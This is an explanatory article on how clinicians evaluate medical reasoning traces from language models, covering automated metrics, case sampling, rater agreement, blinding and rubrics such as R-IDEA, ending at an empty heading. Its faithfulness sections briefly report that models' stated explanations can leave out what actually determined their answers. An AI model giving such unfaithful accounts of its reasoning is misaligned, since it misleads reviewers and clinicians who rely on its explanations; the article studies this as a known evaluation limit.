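# Expert review of medical reasoning written by language models: design, rater agreement and limits

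## What expert review of medical reasoning is and what automated scores leave out

Expert review of medical reasoning is a way to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Clinicians or other qualified people read what a model has written about a medical question and judge its quality with scores, written comments or both. Researchers use it because the usual tests of medical models are exams with an answer key, and a model can pass an exam while giving explanations that doctors would reject.

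Reviewers often read a reasoning trace, the text in which a model sets out steps towards its answer. Many models write one when the prompt asks for it, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models write one unprompted, because their developers trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. In both cases the trace is generated text, and it may or may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Reviewers usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each, so that two people reading the same trace at least answer the same questions.

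### Scores that need no reader

The alternative to expert review is an automated metric, which is any score computed without a person reading the output. The simplest is answer accuracy. A script ignores the reasoning trace and compares the model's final choice with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, then averages the scores over all the questions.

Text-similarity metrics compare the trace with a reference rationale, the reasoning steps that experts wrote for the same case. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words that a language model has learned, so it can give credit for synonyms. These scores take very little computation, but they rate "the scan confirms pneumonia" and "the scan excludes pneumonia" as similar because only one word differs. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) also note in *Automating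 expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* that models tend to repeat details of the case, which can make a weak rationale look accurate.

A model judge is a second language model instructed to grade the first one's output. Some judges receive a reference rationale and check the output against it step by step. Others receive no reference and must first estimate which steps a good rationale would need. A model judge can handle paraphrase and negation far better than a word count can, but it can also make medical mistakes.

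### A wrong answer with two of three steps right

Zhou and colleagues built MedThink-Bench, a test set of 500 hard medical questions, each with a rationale that medical experts broke into separate steps. One question in their preprint concerns a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke. He develops a fever of 38.4°C and coughs up pus. His chest crackles on the right side, and an X-ray shows a new dense patch in the lung there. The question asks which of five microbes is the most likely cause. The answer key gives *Staphylococcus aureus*, but Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

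| Expert step | Model's rationale | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, white-cell count and share of neutrophils (a type of white cell) suggest a bacterial infection | Draws the same conclusion from the same findings | Yes |
| New fever, cough and X-ray change a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia | Looks for the cause among the microbes of hospital-acquired pneumonia | Yes |
| In early-onset hospital-acquired pneumonia without a ventilator, *S. aureus* is the commonest cause | States that *S. pneumoniae* can cause hospital-acquired pneumonia | No |

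The reasoning score is the share of required steps that appear in the rationale, which here is 2/3. Accuracy is 0. From accuracy alone, a developer would not know that the model correctly identified a bacterial infection and where the patient caught it, but was wrong about which microbe is most common in that setting.

The 2/3 score also misses an error in the model's rationale, which describes a white-cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre as slightly elevated when it is within the normal adult range. The score counts the correct steps present and deducts nothing for false statements. It also gives every step equal weight, although the missing step matters most for treatment, because penicillin often works against *S. pneumoniae* and usually fails against *S. aureus*. A clinician might also dispute the reference itself, since a common convention reserves "early-onset" for roughly the first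 four days in hospital and this patient had been there a week. A reviewer with room for comments could raise all of these problems.

### A right answer by flawed steps

Suppose another model, given the same patient, wrongly assumes that he caught pneumonia before admission, falsely claims that *S. aureus* is the usual cause of such infections, and answers *S. aureus*. Its accuracy score is 1, the same as for a model that got all three steps right, while Llama's is 0. Its rationale scores at most 1/3 against the expert steps, for recognising a bacterial infection. The flawed reasoning would matter for a patient who did catch pneumonia before admission, because the false claim would lead the model to the wrong microbe.

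That trace is invented, but Zhou and colleagues report a real case of flawed reasoning that led to a correct answer, and an earlier study gives some idea of how often this happens. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), one medical expert read 50 traces that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had written for US licensing-exam questions. Of the 16 traces that ended in a right answer, 2 contained an incorrect reasoning step and 4 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 20 contained at least one correct reasoning step. In this sample, wrong answers often came with partly right reasoning, but right answers did not often come with bad reasoning. Sixteen traces is a very small sample, though, and 2 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

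Later studies differ on how closely correct answers and good reasoning go together. Zhou and colleagues found that experts did not give the most accurate of the twelve models the highest score for reasoning. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis and reasoning scores over 3,033 combinations of case and model (1 would mean both scores rank them in the same order). Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a rationale in the inpatient study had to match an expert panel's reasoning closely to score high, which is hard to do with a different diagnosis. Even a correlation of 0.85 doesn't identify which correct answers rest on a faulty step.

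### Four things a reviewer may be judging

A reviewer who has to say whether a piece of medical reasoning is good could be judging any of the following:

- correctness of the conclusion: whether the diagnosis or treatment at the end is right
- soundness of the steps: whether each statement is true and each inference holds for this patient
- coherence of the text: whether it reads as a connected argument, without gaps or contradictions
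- faithfulness: whether the stated explanation reflects what actually determined the model's answer

The distinction between conclusion and steps is the most familiar. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, calls them "reasoning outcome" and "reasoning behaviour", and criticizes most studies for measuring only the outcome. Coherence gets less attention and is the easiest of the four to mistake for the others.

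In another invented trace for the stroke patient, the model reasons that serious illness lowers resistance to infection and that tuberculosis takes hold when resistance is low. Tuberculosis causes fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and the patient has all three, so the model concludes that the most likely cause is *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, option C. The text is coherent, but the conclusion is wrong. The argument is also unsound because it ignores timing. Tuberculosis usually comes on over weeks, and this man fell ill suddenly in a hospital bed. If the prompt had opened with five sample questions whose answer was always C, and that pattern had tipped the model towards C, the explanation would be unfaithful too.

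Real traces have the same weakness. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a statement in a medical trace can seem plausible on its own even when an earlier decision has put the reasoning on a wrong diagnostic path. A reviewer who checks one sentence at a time may therefore locate the error several steps late, or miss it.

Fluent text also persuades people. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes an experiment in which nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. This is a reason to recruit clinicians as reviewers,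 though they can be swayed too.

Faithfulness differs from the other three because it depends on how the model produced its answer. A reviewer can check a conclusion against the answer key and a step against medical knowledge, but cannot tell from the trace whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. *MamaReason* (2026) cites experiments in which models' explanations left out influences on their answers.

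Some rubrics score several of these objects separately. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians judged factual errors and potential harm together, and logical coherence separately. A coherent but dangerous trace could therefore score well on coherence and badly on errors and harm, a difference that a single overall rating out of five would have hidden.

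### From rated answers to full traces

The July 2022 version of the InstructGPT study already included its expert reading of traces. Clinician ratings became prominent later, through Google's *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), first released as a preprint in December 2022. The paper's model, Flan-PaLM, scored 67.6% on licensing-style questions, a record at the time. Clinicians who read its longer answers to health questions from the public judged only 61.9% of them to agree with scientific consensus, and 29.7% to be potentially harmful.

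For those ratings, nine clinicians judged answers to 140 questions. Each answer went to one clinician, who did not know whether a model or a doctor had written it. The rubric had separate items for evidence of correct reasoning and evidence of incorrect reasoning, because a long answer can contain both. After the team tuned the model further on example answers from clinicians and renamed it Med-PaLM, the share of answers that omitted important information fell from 47.6% to 15.3%, but the share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%. An exam score would not have shown this trade-off, though the rise could easily be noise because each answer had only one rating.

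*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger follow-up evaluation, of Med-PaLM 2, in which physicians from a pool of 15 compared pairs of answers to 1,066 questions on nine criteria, including the quality of the reasoning steps. The team acknowledged that its rubric was "not a formally validated qualitative instrument".

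In both Google studies, the reviewers read short, finished answers. The median Med-PaLM 2 answer on the 140-question set was 794 characters long. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series (2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) changed what reviewers read, and R1 returns its whole reasoning trace along with the answer. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested R1 on 100 exam questions and counted responses under 5,000 characters as short.

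R1 answered 93 of the 100 correctly, and a clinician reviewed the seven failures. In one, the trace correctly identifies a clot cutting off the blood supply to a limb and notes the urgency, but it goes straight to surgery without first starting a drip of heparin, an anticlotting drug. Scoring against an answer key would only mark this answer wrong, while the clinician's note shows that the diagnosis was right and the order of treatment was wrong. The detailed notes cover only wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the 93 correct answers rested on flawed steps, which an accuracy score can't detect either. In the 2026 study of counterfactual reasoning, the two physicians read traces from both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

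### Why the samples are small

Those two physicians read 12 pairs of traces. The InstructGPT study had 50 traces, and Moëll and colleagues stopped at 100 questions so that people could analyse the output. Samples this small are normal because expert review takes so long. On MedThink-Bench, expert scoring took 3,708 minutes on average, or about 62 hours, against 9 minutes for all the text-similarity metrics together. That average probably covers one model's answers to the 500 questions, which would be a little over seven minutes per rationale. At that rate, comparing twelve models would take over 700 hours, not counting the time for a second expert to check the first.

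Clinics face the same constraint. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did not show the system's reasoning traces to primary care doctors, largely because the traces were too long for them to read before seeing the patient. Moëll and colleagues also found that R1's longer responses were more likely to be wrong, so the traces that most need expert review tend to take the longest to read.

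## Choosing the cases and the reviewers

A clinician needs seven minutes or more to read each trace, so most teams can pay for reviews of between a dozen and a few hundred traces. The teams have to choose these from a much larger pool, and careful scoring can't make up for a poor choice of cases or reviewers.

Two literature surveys describe what researchers usually do. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) examined 142 studies and proposed a standard procedure called QUEST, an acronym for its five groups of criteria. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) covered 71 studies published up to July 2025, all but one of which tested a version of ChatGPT. Both surveys are mainly about finished answers, but a team reviewing reasoning traces faces the same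 decisions.

### Random, stratified or hand-picked cases

In a simple random sample, every output in a defined pool has the same chance of selection, so the share of flawed outputs in the sample estimates the share in that pool, but not in any other. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) drew 30 posts at random from a collection of questions that people had put to doctors on the forum Reddit. Ratings of the models' replies are a poor guide to how the same models would answer a hospital doctor. A related method is to take consecutive cases, which stops a team from skipping the awkward ones. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* covers 120 consecutive cases from nine departments of a Spanish university hospital.

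Random samples contain few examples of anything rare. Fifty traces drawn at random from DeepSeek R1's 100 exam answers would include only about three or four of its seven wrong ones. A team that wants to study both right and wrong answers can stratify, which means dividing the pool into groups and sampling each one separately. It then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of the pool. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and clinicians read 25 traces with right answers and 25 with wrong ones. They find a flawed step in 4 of the traces with right answers (16%) and 20 of those with wrong answers (80%). The raw total is 24 out of 50, or 48%, but the estimate for the whole pool is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 22%.

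Teams can also stratify cases by specialty or, if the cases describe patients, by type of patient. Tam and colleagues found that most prompts in the 142 studies they reviewed did not describe a patient, and they give the example of a question about sudden blurred vision with no patient details. A review built on such prompts can't show whether a model reasons worse about older patients or pregnant women, for example.

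Hand-picked cases are useful for finding out how a model fails, as with the missing heparin in one of R1's wrong answers. But a percentage calculated from them mostly reflects how the researchers picked them, whether they looked for "interesting" cases or "typical" ones.

### How many cases

If clinicians read 50 independent outputs and find no serious errors, that result is still compatible with a serious error in about one output in 17. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 7.1%.

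The same formula gives the chance of missing a known flaw. If 2% of a model's outputs contain a dangerous dosing mistake, the chance that none of 50 outputs contains it is 0.98^50, or about 0.36.

| Independent outputs read | 95% upper bound if none has a serious error | Chance that a flaw in 2% of outputs never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 7% |
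| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The table includes a row for 130 because QUEST recommends at least 130 outputs for tools that support clinical decisions or answer patients' questions, and 100 for other uses. Most of the studies that Tam and colleagues surveyed had 100 or fewer. However, they based their recommendation on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in those studies, so it reflects the practice of the larger reviews rather than a target error rate. A team would do better to start from the error rate it needs to rule out. To rule out a serious error rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 300 outputs without finding a serious error, which would take one reader roughly 37 hours at the pace of MedThink-Bench.

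These bounds also assume that readers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, the bound for 50 clean outputs rises from 5.8% to about 8.3%.

Measuring rare harm takes far more cases than measuring average quality. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared 144 answers from a chatbot with 144 from clinicians, all about readings from continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear. Three raters scored each answer. The chatbot averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.69 to 0.87, is narrow enough to make the study good evidence about average quality. Raters recorded a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings (0.7%) for each group, but those 432 ratings cover only 144 answers. If the three concerns were about three different answers,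 raters flagged 2.1% of the answers in that group, and the true rate could easily be around 5%, so the study is fairly weak evidence about serious harm.

### Several outputs from one case

A similar problem arises when a team collects several outputs for each case, by running several models on it or one model several times. Outputs for the same case tend to share its difficulty, so the fifth adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information:

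effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of outputs, m is the number per case, and ρ (rho) is the within-case correlation, which is 0 if outputs for the same case are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always get the same score. For 200 outputs from 40 cases, m is 5. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 outputs are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. If none of them contains a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 4.4%, whereas treating all 200 as independent would give 1.5%.

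Collecting more outputs from the same cases barely increases the effective sample. Ten per case would double the reading to 400 outputs but raise the effective sample only from 67 to 73. With 40 cases and this correlation, it can never exceed 80. A team that can review 200 outputs and wants an overall error rate should, if possible, find 200 different cases. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* collected answers from three models to each of its 30 posts. If the correlation were again 0.5, its 90 answers would count as 45 when estimating the overall error rate.

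Shared cases are an advantage for comparing models, though. When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty of each question affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be with a separate set of cases for each model. The 0.5 is an assumption, and a team should estimate the correlation from its own ratings. The best design therefore depends on whether the team wants to know how often a model fails or which of two models is better.

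### Who reviews

Of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues surveyed, 51 used only clinicians from one specialty. Five used clinicians from several specialties, nine mixed clinicians with other people such as patients or students, and three used no clinicians. The remaining three did not specify their reviewers clearly.

Reviewers from one specialty know their subject but may share the same gaps in knowledge. For the stroke patient with pneumonia described earlier, three neurologists might all accept the claim that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the most likely cause, where a specialist in infectious diseases would object. Because the neurologists would agree perfectly, their scores would not reveal the problem. Recruiting from one hospital carries a similar risk, because its staff learn the same local habits. Tam and colleagues found that most studies of tools for clinicians recruited reviewers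 within a single institution.

Reviewers can be matched to cases, as in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which gave practising US physicians questions from their own specialty. Reviewers should also suit the criteria they rate. Yang and colleagues criticise studies in which clinicians judged whether a text was easy for patients to understand, which patients could have judged themselves. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* sensibly had five physicians rate logic, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and ten laypeople rate how understandable, trustworthy and actionable the answers were.

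Readers can judge these choices only if the paper describes them. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, asks authors to report the assessors' qualifications, the instructions they received and how closely they agreed.

### How many reviewers per output

Panels are usually small. In Yang and colleagues' survey, 47 of the 71 studies had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. QUEST recommends six reviewers for clinical uses and four for education and research, though the minimum in a worked example in the same paper is seven.

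The size of a panel can differ from the number of people who read each output. The Spanish study of discharge reports had ten physicians, but only one judged each case, so its ratings can't show whether a second physician would have agreed. The first Med-PaLM evaluation had the same limitation. All five physicians in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* rated every answer, so that smaller panel gives more information about agreement.

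Assigning more readers to each output leaves time to review fewer outputs. Suppose a team can pay for 150 readings, a serious error occurs in 2% of outputs, and each reader independently catches 70% of such errors. If one reader sees each of 150 outputs, the chance that the review catches no errors is about 12%. If three readers see each of 50 outputs, it is about 37%, even though three readers together would catch 97% of the errors in the outputs they read. Using one reader per output is therefore better for finding rare errors. The advantage is larger still if readers tend to miss the same errors, because the second and third readers then catch fewer additional ones.

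If only one person reads each output, nobody checks whether a flagged error is real. A reasonable compromise, which also takes 150 readings, is to have three people read each of 30 outputs, to measure agreement, and one person read each of another 60. A second clinician can then check whatever the single readers flagged, which adds little work if serious errors are rare.

### Training and independence

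Authors in Yang and colleagues' survey reported subjectivity more often than any other limitation, for both clinical and public health uses. In the clinical studies, the second most common limitation was having too few reviewers. Some of this subjectivity is real medical disagreement, which training should not remove. But authors also described reviewers who interpreted the same criterion differently, struggled to tell neighbouring grades apart or had too little training. A team can address those problems before scoring starts.

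QUEST gives a worked example in which an emergency department wants to evaluate models that summarise clinical notes. The department recruits four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist and gives them two hours of training. The reviewers first score ten outputs with the original records beside them, discuss their differences, and help revise the written guideline. They then score the full set over two weeks.

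The ten practice outputs should stay out of the final results because reviewers have already discussed them. QUEST, however, allows a team to revise the guideline, retrain the reviewers and repeat the evaluation until they reach consensus, for example a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.7. Repetition may well produce a clearer rubric, but because the team stops only once agreement is high, the final figure is close to meaningless as a description of how clinicians would judge the outputs on their own. Reviewers may also have learned to follow the most confident person in the group. A team that uses this procedure should also report the agreement from the first round and test the final guideline on new outputs.

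Independence means that each reviewer scores without seeing or hearing the others' scores. If three colleagues discuss a trace and then each enter a 4, their scores are closer to one independent rating than three. Discussion belongs in adjudication, after the team has saved the original scores.

Reviewers should also not be the people who wrote the reference answers, since a doctor who wrote the reference is likely to favour traces that resemble it. In QUEST's second worked example, on sorting emergency patients by urgency, one group of experts decides how urgent each case is without seeing the model's output, and three other physicians and three nurses then review that output.

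### Blinding to who wrote the text

Reviewers who know that a text came from a particular model, or from any model, may let that reputation affect their ratings, and blinding hides the source from them. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues surveyed, 41 explicitly used blinded reviews, 20 used unblinded ones, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

Researchers have shown people the same advice under different labels, with mixed results. In *Do as AI say* (2021), human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays. Radiologists rated it lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI system, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians rated advice higher under an AI label. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital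 medical advice* (2024), members of the public rated advice labelled as human more reliable and more empathic, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation.

In the newest study, the label hardly mattered. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written advice as highly as specialists' advice. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed it came from. Doctors may have grown used to AI by 2026, but the experiments also differ in their readers and tasks, so the change over time could be a coincidence. The inconsistent results are a good reason to blind reviewers to the source, because nobody can correct for a bias whose direction is unknown. "Nearly identical" also leaves room for a small effect, which could change the ranking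 of two models with close scores.

Removing the author's name doesn't stop reviewers from guessing the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not reliably tell AI-written advice from experts' advice, yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. Because the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, the preference may reflect prejudice against AI, or the participants may equally have liked a piece of advice first and then credited it to an expert. Teams can at least ask reviewers to guess the source after scoring, and report whether the guesses were better than chance.

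Style can also reveal an answer's source. In the diabetes study, the chatbot's answers were longer than the clinicians', and some tools have a recognisable layout or way of citing papers. A team can remove these features, but then reviewers no longer judge the product that doctors use. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* lists this among the trade-offs in evaluating clinical tools.

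### A blinded comparison and its disputed result

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In the expert-review part, 12 practising US clinicians rated answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which system had written them. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* puts the total at 1,800 annotations. The study also included Google's AI search summaries, so that total would fit three ratings for each of six answers per query.

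The clinicians rated the general models higher for accuracy, completeness and clarity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. The general models also scored higher on 500 exam-style questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini and 89.6% for OpenEvidence.

Blinding was valuable here because many American doctors already have an opinion of OpenEvidence. The journalist Spichak reports the company's estimate that 40% of physicians use it. If the blinding worked, those opinions can't explain the result.

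But the 1,800 annotations cover only 100 queries, and the argument is partly about those queries. CED Clinic notes that they had first been put to a general-purpose model, and OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had not released them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* was also blinded, and its results contrast with earlier findings that general tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. The paper suggests that clinicians may use the two kinds of tool for different purposes and phrase their questions differently. If so, questions collected from one kind of tool may favour it, and blinding the reviewers would not remove that advantage. A fairer test would draw queries from both kinds of tool and report the results separately.

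### Blinding to the reference answer and the automated verdict

The reference answer and an automated metric's score can also sway a reviewer. In *Do as AI say*, physicians made significantly worse diagnoses after receiving inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. A model judge's verdict is a form of advice too. If clinicians see it before they score, their agreement with the judge will partly reflect its influence, and their ratings will no longer be an independent check on it. There is no good reason to show the verdict before the clinicians have finished scoring.

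It is harder to decide whether reviewers should see the reference answer. Without it, they may miss errors outside their own field, but seeing it may lead them to mark down a sound argument for a different diagnosis or excuse weak steps that reach the right answer. QUEST's example on emergency patients has reviewers compare the model's decision with both the reference and their own assessment, but does not specify which should come first.

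A team can collect scores both without and with the reference answer, but the order matters. Reviewers first read only the case and the trace and submit their scores, which the software locks. They then see the reference answer and may enter a second set of scores, with a reason for each change. If a score drops, the reviewer may have missed an error the first time or may have deferred to the reference. The written reason helps an adjudicator decide which.

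## The questions reviewers answer and the scales they use

A score of 4 out of 5 means little unless readers know what question the reviewer was answering. Most reviews use one of five formats or combine several.

| Format | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does | What the team gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | The case, one output, and a description of each score | Picks a score for each quality | A number per quality, usually from 1 to 5 |
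| Yes/no criteria | The case, one output, and a list of statements | Decides whether the output meets each one | A list of yeses and noes, sometimes with weights |
| Reference steps | The case, one output, and an expert's reasoning in steps | Looks for each step in the output | The share of steps present |
| Paired choice | The case and two outputs, in random order | Picks the better one | A preference or a tie |
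| Free comments | The case and one output | Writes down what is wrong, for someone to sort into error types | Notes, and a count for each type |

### Graded scales

A graded scale lets reviewers give partial credit, for example to a trace that is mostly sound but barely addresses a test result that doesn't fit. It works only if reviewers mean the same thing by each number, so a good rubric gives each score an anchor, a short description of an output that deserves it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) provides anchors from 1 to 5 for seven domains, including factual accuracy, clinical safety and the reasoning process. It divides the reasoning process into validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness, so a trace can score 5 for coherence and 2 for completeness.

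Graded scales often fail because one item covers several judgements. If "reasoning quality" is a single item, one reviewer may give a 3 because the trace overlooks a diagnosis and another may give a 3 because it rambles, so their scores match even though they found different faults. With separate items, one error can count several times. A wrong drug dose, for example, can lower the scores for accuracy, validity and safety. Raters who use Jiang and colleagues' rubric record such an error once and list every score it affects. They also flag safety-critical errors separately, because good prose could offset a dangerous recommendation in an average score. The team has not yet tested whether reviewers who use the rubric agree.

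### Turning "coherence" into questions

"Is the reasoning coherent?" is a poor item, because reviewers could be thinking of at least four different things. For the stroke patient with pneumonia, a trace could fail on any of them:

- logical order: the trace rules out tuberculosis "given the timing described above" but has not yet described any timing
- absence of contradiction: it calls the white-cell count normal, then cites a raised count as a sign of infection
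- fit between evidence and conclusion: every finding it cites points to *S. aureus*, but it concludes that *S. pneumoniae* is the cause
- agreement between trace and final answer: it concludes that *S. aureus* is the cause, then gives the letter for a different microbe

Reviewers should count only the contradictions that a trace leaves unresolved, because reasoning models often revise their answer by proposing a diagnosis and later dropping it. The rubric also has to specify which evidence counts when reviewers judge fit. The invented tuberculosis trace described earlier passes if reviewers consider only the findings it cites, but fails if they consider the whole case, including how suddenly the man fell ill. The first approach tests coherence, and the second tests whether the reasoning is medically sound. Jiang and colleagues score support for each inference under validity, separately from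 coherence. Either arrangement can work if every reviewer follows the same one.

A five-point item that combines the four questions could have these anchors:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | The trace introduces every fact before relying on it, leaves no contradiction unresolved, cites evidence that supports its conclusion, and matches the final answer |
| 4 | One fact appears late or one link is missing, but the argument is still easy to follow |
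| 3 | A gap or unresolved contradiction affects a side issue, and the main argument holds |
| 2 | A gap or unresolved contradiction affects the main argument, so the cited evidence does not adequately support the conclusion |
| 1 | The final answer conflicts with the trace, or a reader cannot reconstruct the argument |

The same item as yes/no criteria would be:

1. Does the trace introduce every fact before relying on it?
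2. Is it free of unresolved contradictions?
3. Does the evidence it cites support its conclusion?
4. Does the final answer match that conclusion?

Suppose a trace is flawless until the model gives the wrong letter. It scores 1 on the scale but meets three of the four criteria. The scale's anchors reflect a judgement about which faults matter most, while a count of criteria met treats a mismatched answer as no worse than a misplaced sentence. But the four separate answers show what went wrong, which a score of 1 does not, so a team that uses the criteria should report each one separately. It could also save clinicians' time by giving the first and last questions to careful readers without medical training.

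Yes/no questions may also improve agreement. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe an experiment called CheckEval, in which splitting subjective scales into yes/no questions raised average agreement among twelve model judges by 0.45. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when only two answers are possible, and clinicians may not respond as model judges do.

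### R-IDEA, a scale for doctors' notes

Teams can also borrow a scale from medical education. Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA, is a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. It has four parts:

- interpretive summary, 0 to 4 points: a concise account of the patient's important features
- differential diagnosis, 0 to 2 points: a prioritised list of possible diagnoses
- explanation, 0 to 2 points: the reasons for the leading diagnosis
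- alternatives, 0 to 2 points: the reasoning about other possible diagnoses

Physicians developed R-IDEA for hospital admission notes by adding anchors to an older tool, IDEA. According to Jiang and colleagues' review, IDEA had intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 and R-IDEA reached 0.84. An intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes. The anchors probably helped, but the physicians who reached 0.84 had written them together while reviewing 90 notes, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

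The best-known use of R-IDEA on a language model is a study of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, divided each of 20 virtual patient cases from a teaching collection into four stages: arrival, questions about symptoms, physical examination and test results. At each stage the model wrote a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, giving 80 responses in total. Two physicians scored every response, and a third reconciled their scores.

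*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports a perfect 10 for 78 of the 80 responses. GPT-4 had a perfect score on 47 of 80, attending (senior) physicians on 28 of 80, and residents (doctors in training) on 16 of 72. The preprint gave the residents' result as 16 of 80. The two raters agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89.

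That kappa of 0.89 depends on only two or three responses, because nearly every score was 10. The published figures would fit, for example, 77 responses that both physicians scored 10, two that both scored 8, and one that got a 10 from one physician and a 9 from the other. In that case, if one physician had given one of the two weak responses a 10 instead of an 8, kappa would have fallen to about 0.56. The study is good evidence that two physicians can recognise a complete write-up, but it had too few flawed ones to show whether they would agree about flaws.

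A more basic doubt is whether a scale for doctors' notes suits text from a model. Writing out alternative diagnoses takes a resident time and thought, so their presence in a note is some evidence that the resident considered them. In the 252 trainee notes used to develop R-IDEA, the average score for alternatives was 0.49 out of 2. A model can write such a passage fluently whenever it is prompted to. o1-preview was prompted for a summary, a ranked list and a justification, which are most of the things that earn points.

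R-IDEA's developers also scored notes without the patients' full charts, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. In an earlier study, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), which supplied the comparison scores for o1-preview, residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but also the fewest responses with errors. The median score was 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attendings and 8 for residents, according to HealthDay (2024). MDedge reports that 13.8% of GPT-4's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% for attendings and 2.8% for residents. Residents may have made fewer errors simply because their answers were shorter, but a scale for reasoning quality should not rank them last without also reflecting their lower error rate.

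Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider, that appeared in the responses at arrival. The median for o1-preview was 0.92, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. The comparison had at most 18 responses per group, so it may have been too small to detect a real advantage. Still, the near-perfect R-IDEA scores are not evidence of safer diagnosis.

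*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) has since applied an adapted R-IDEA to reasoning traces. A model judge scored 1,008 traces from 17 models, and an author checked a random 50. A long trace differs even more from an admission note, because it may mention many diagnoses in passing and earn credit for breadth. R-IDEA is reasonable for checking whether a finished write-up contains the parts a colleague would need. To compare strong models, a team also needs a separate accuracy item and a scale that better distinguishes between high performers.

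### Yes/no criteria and reference steps

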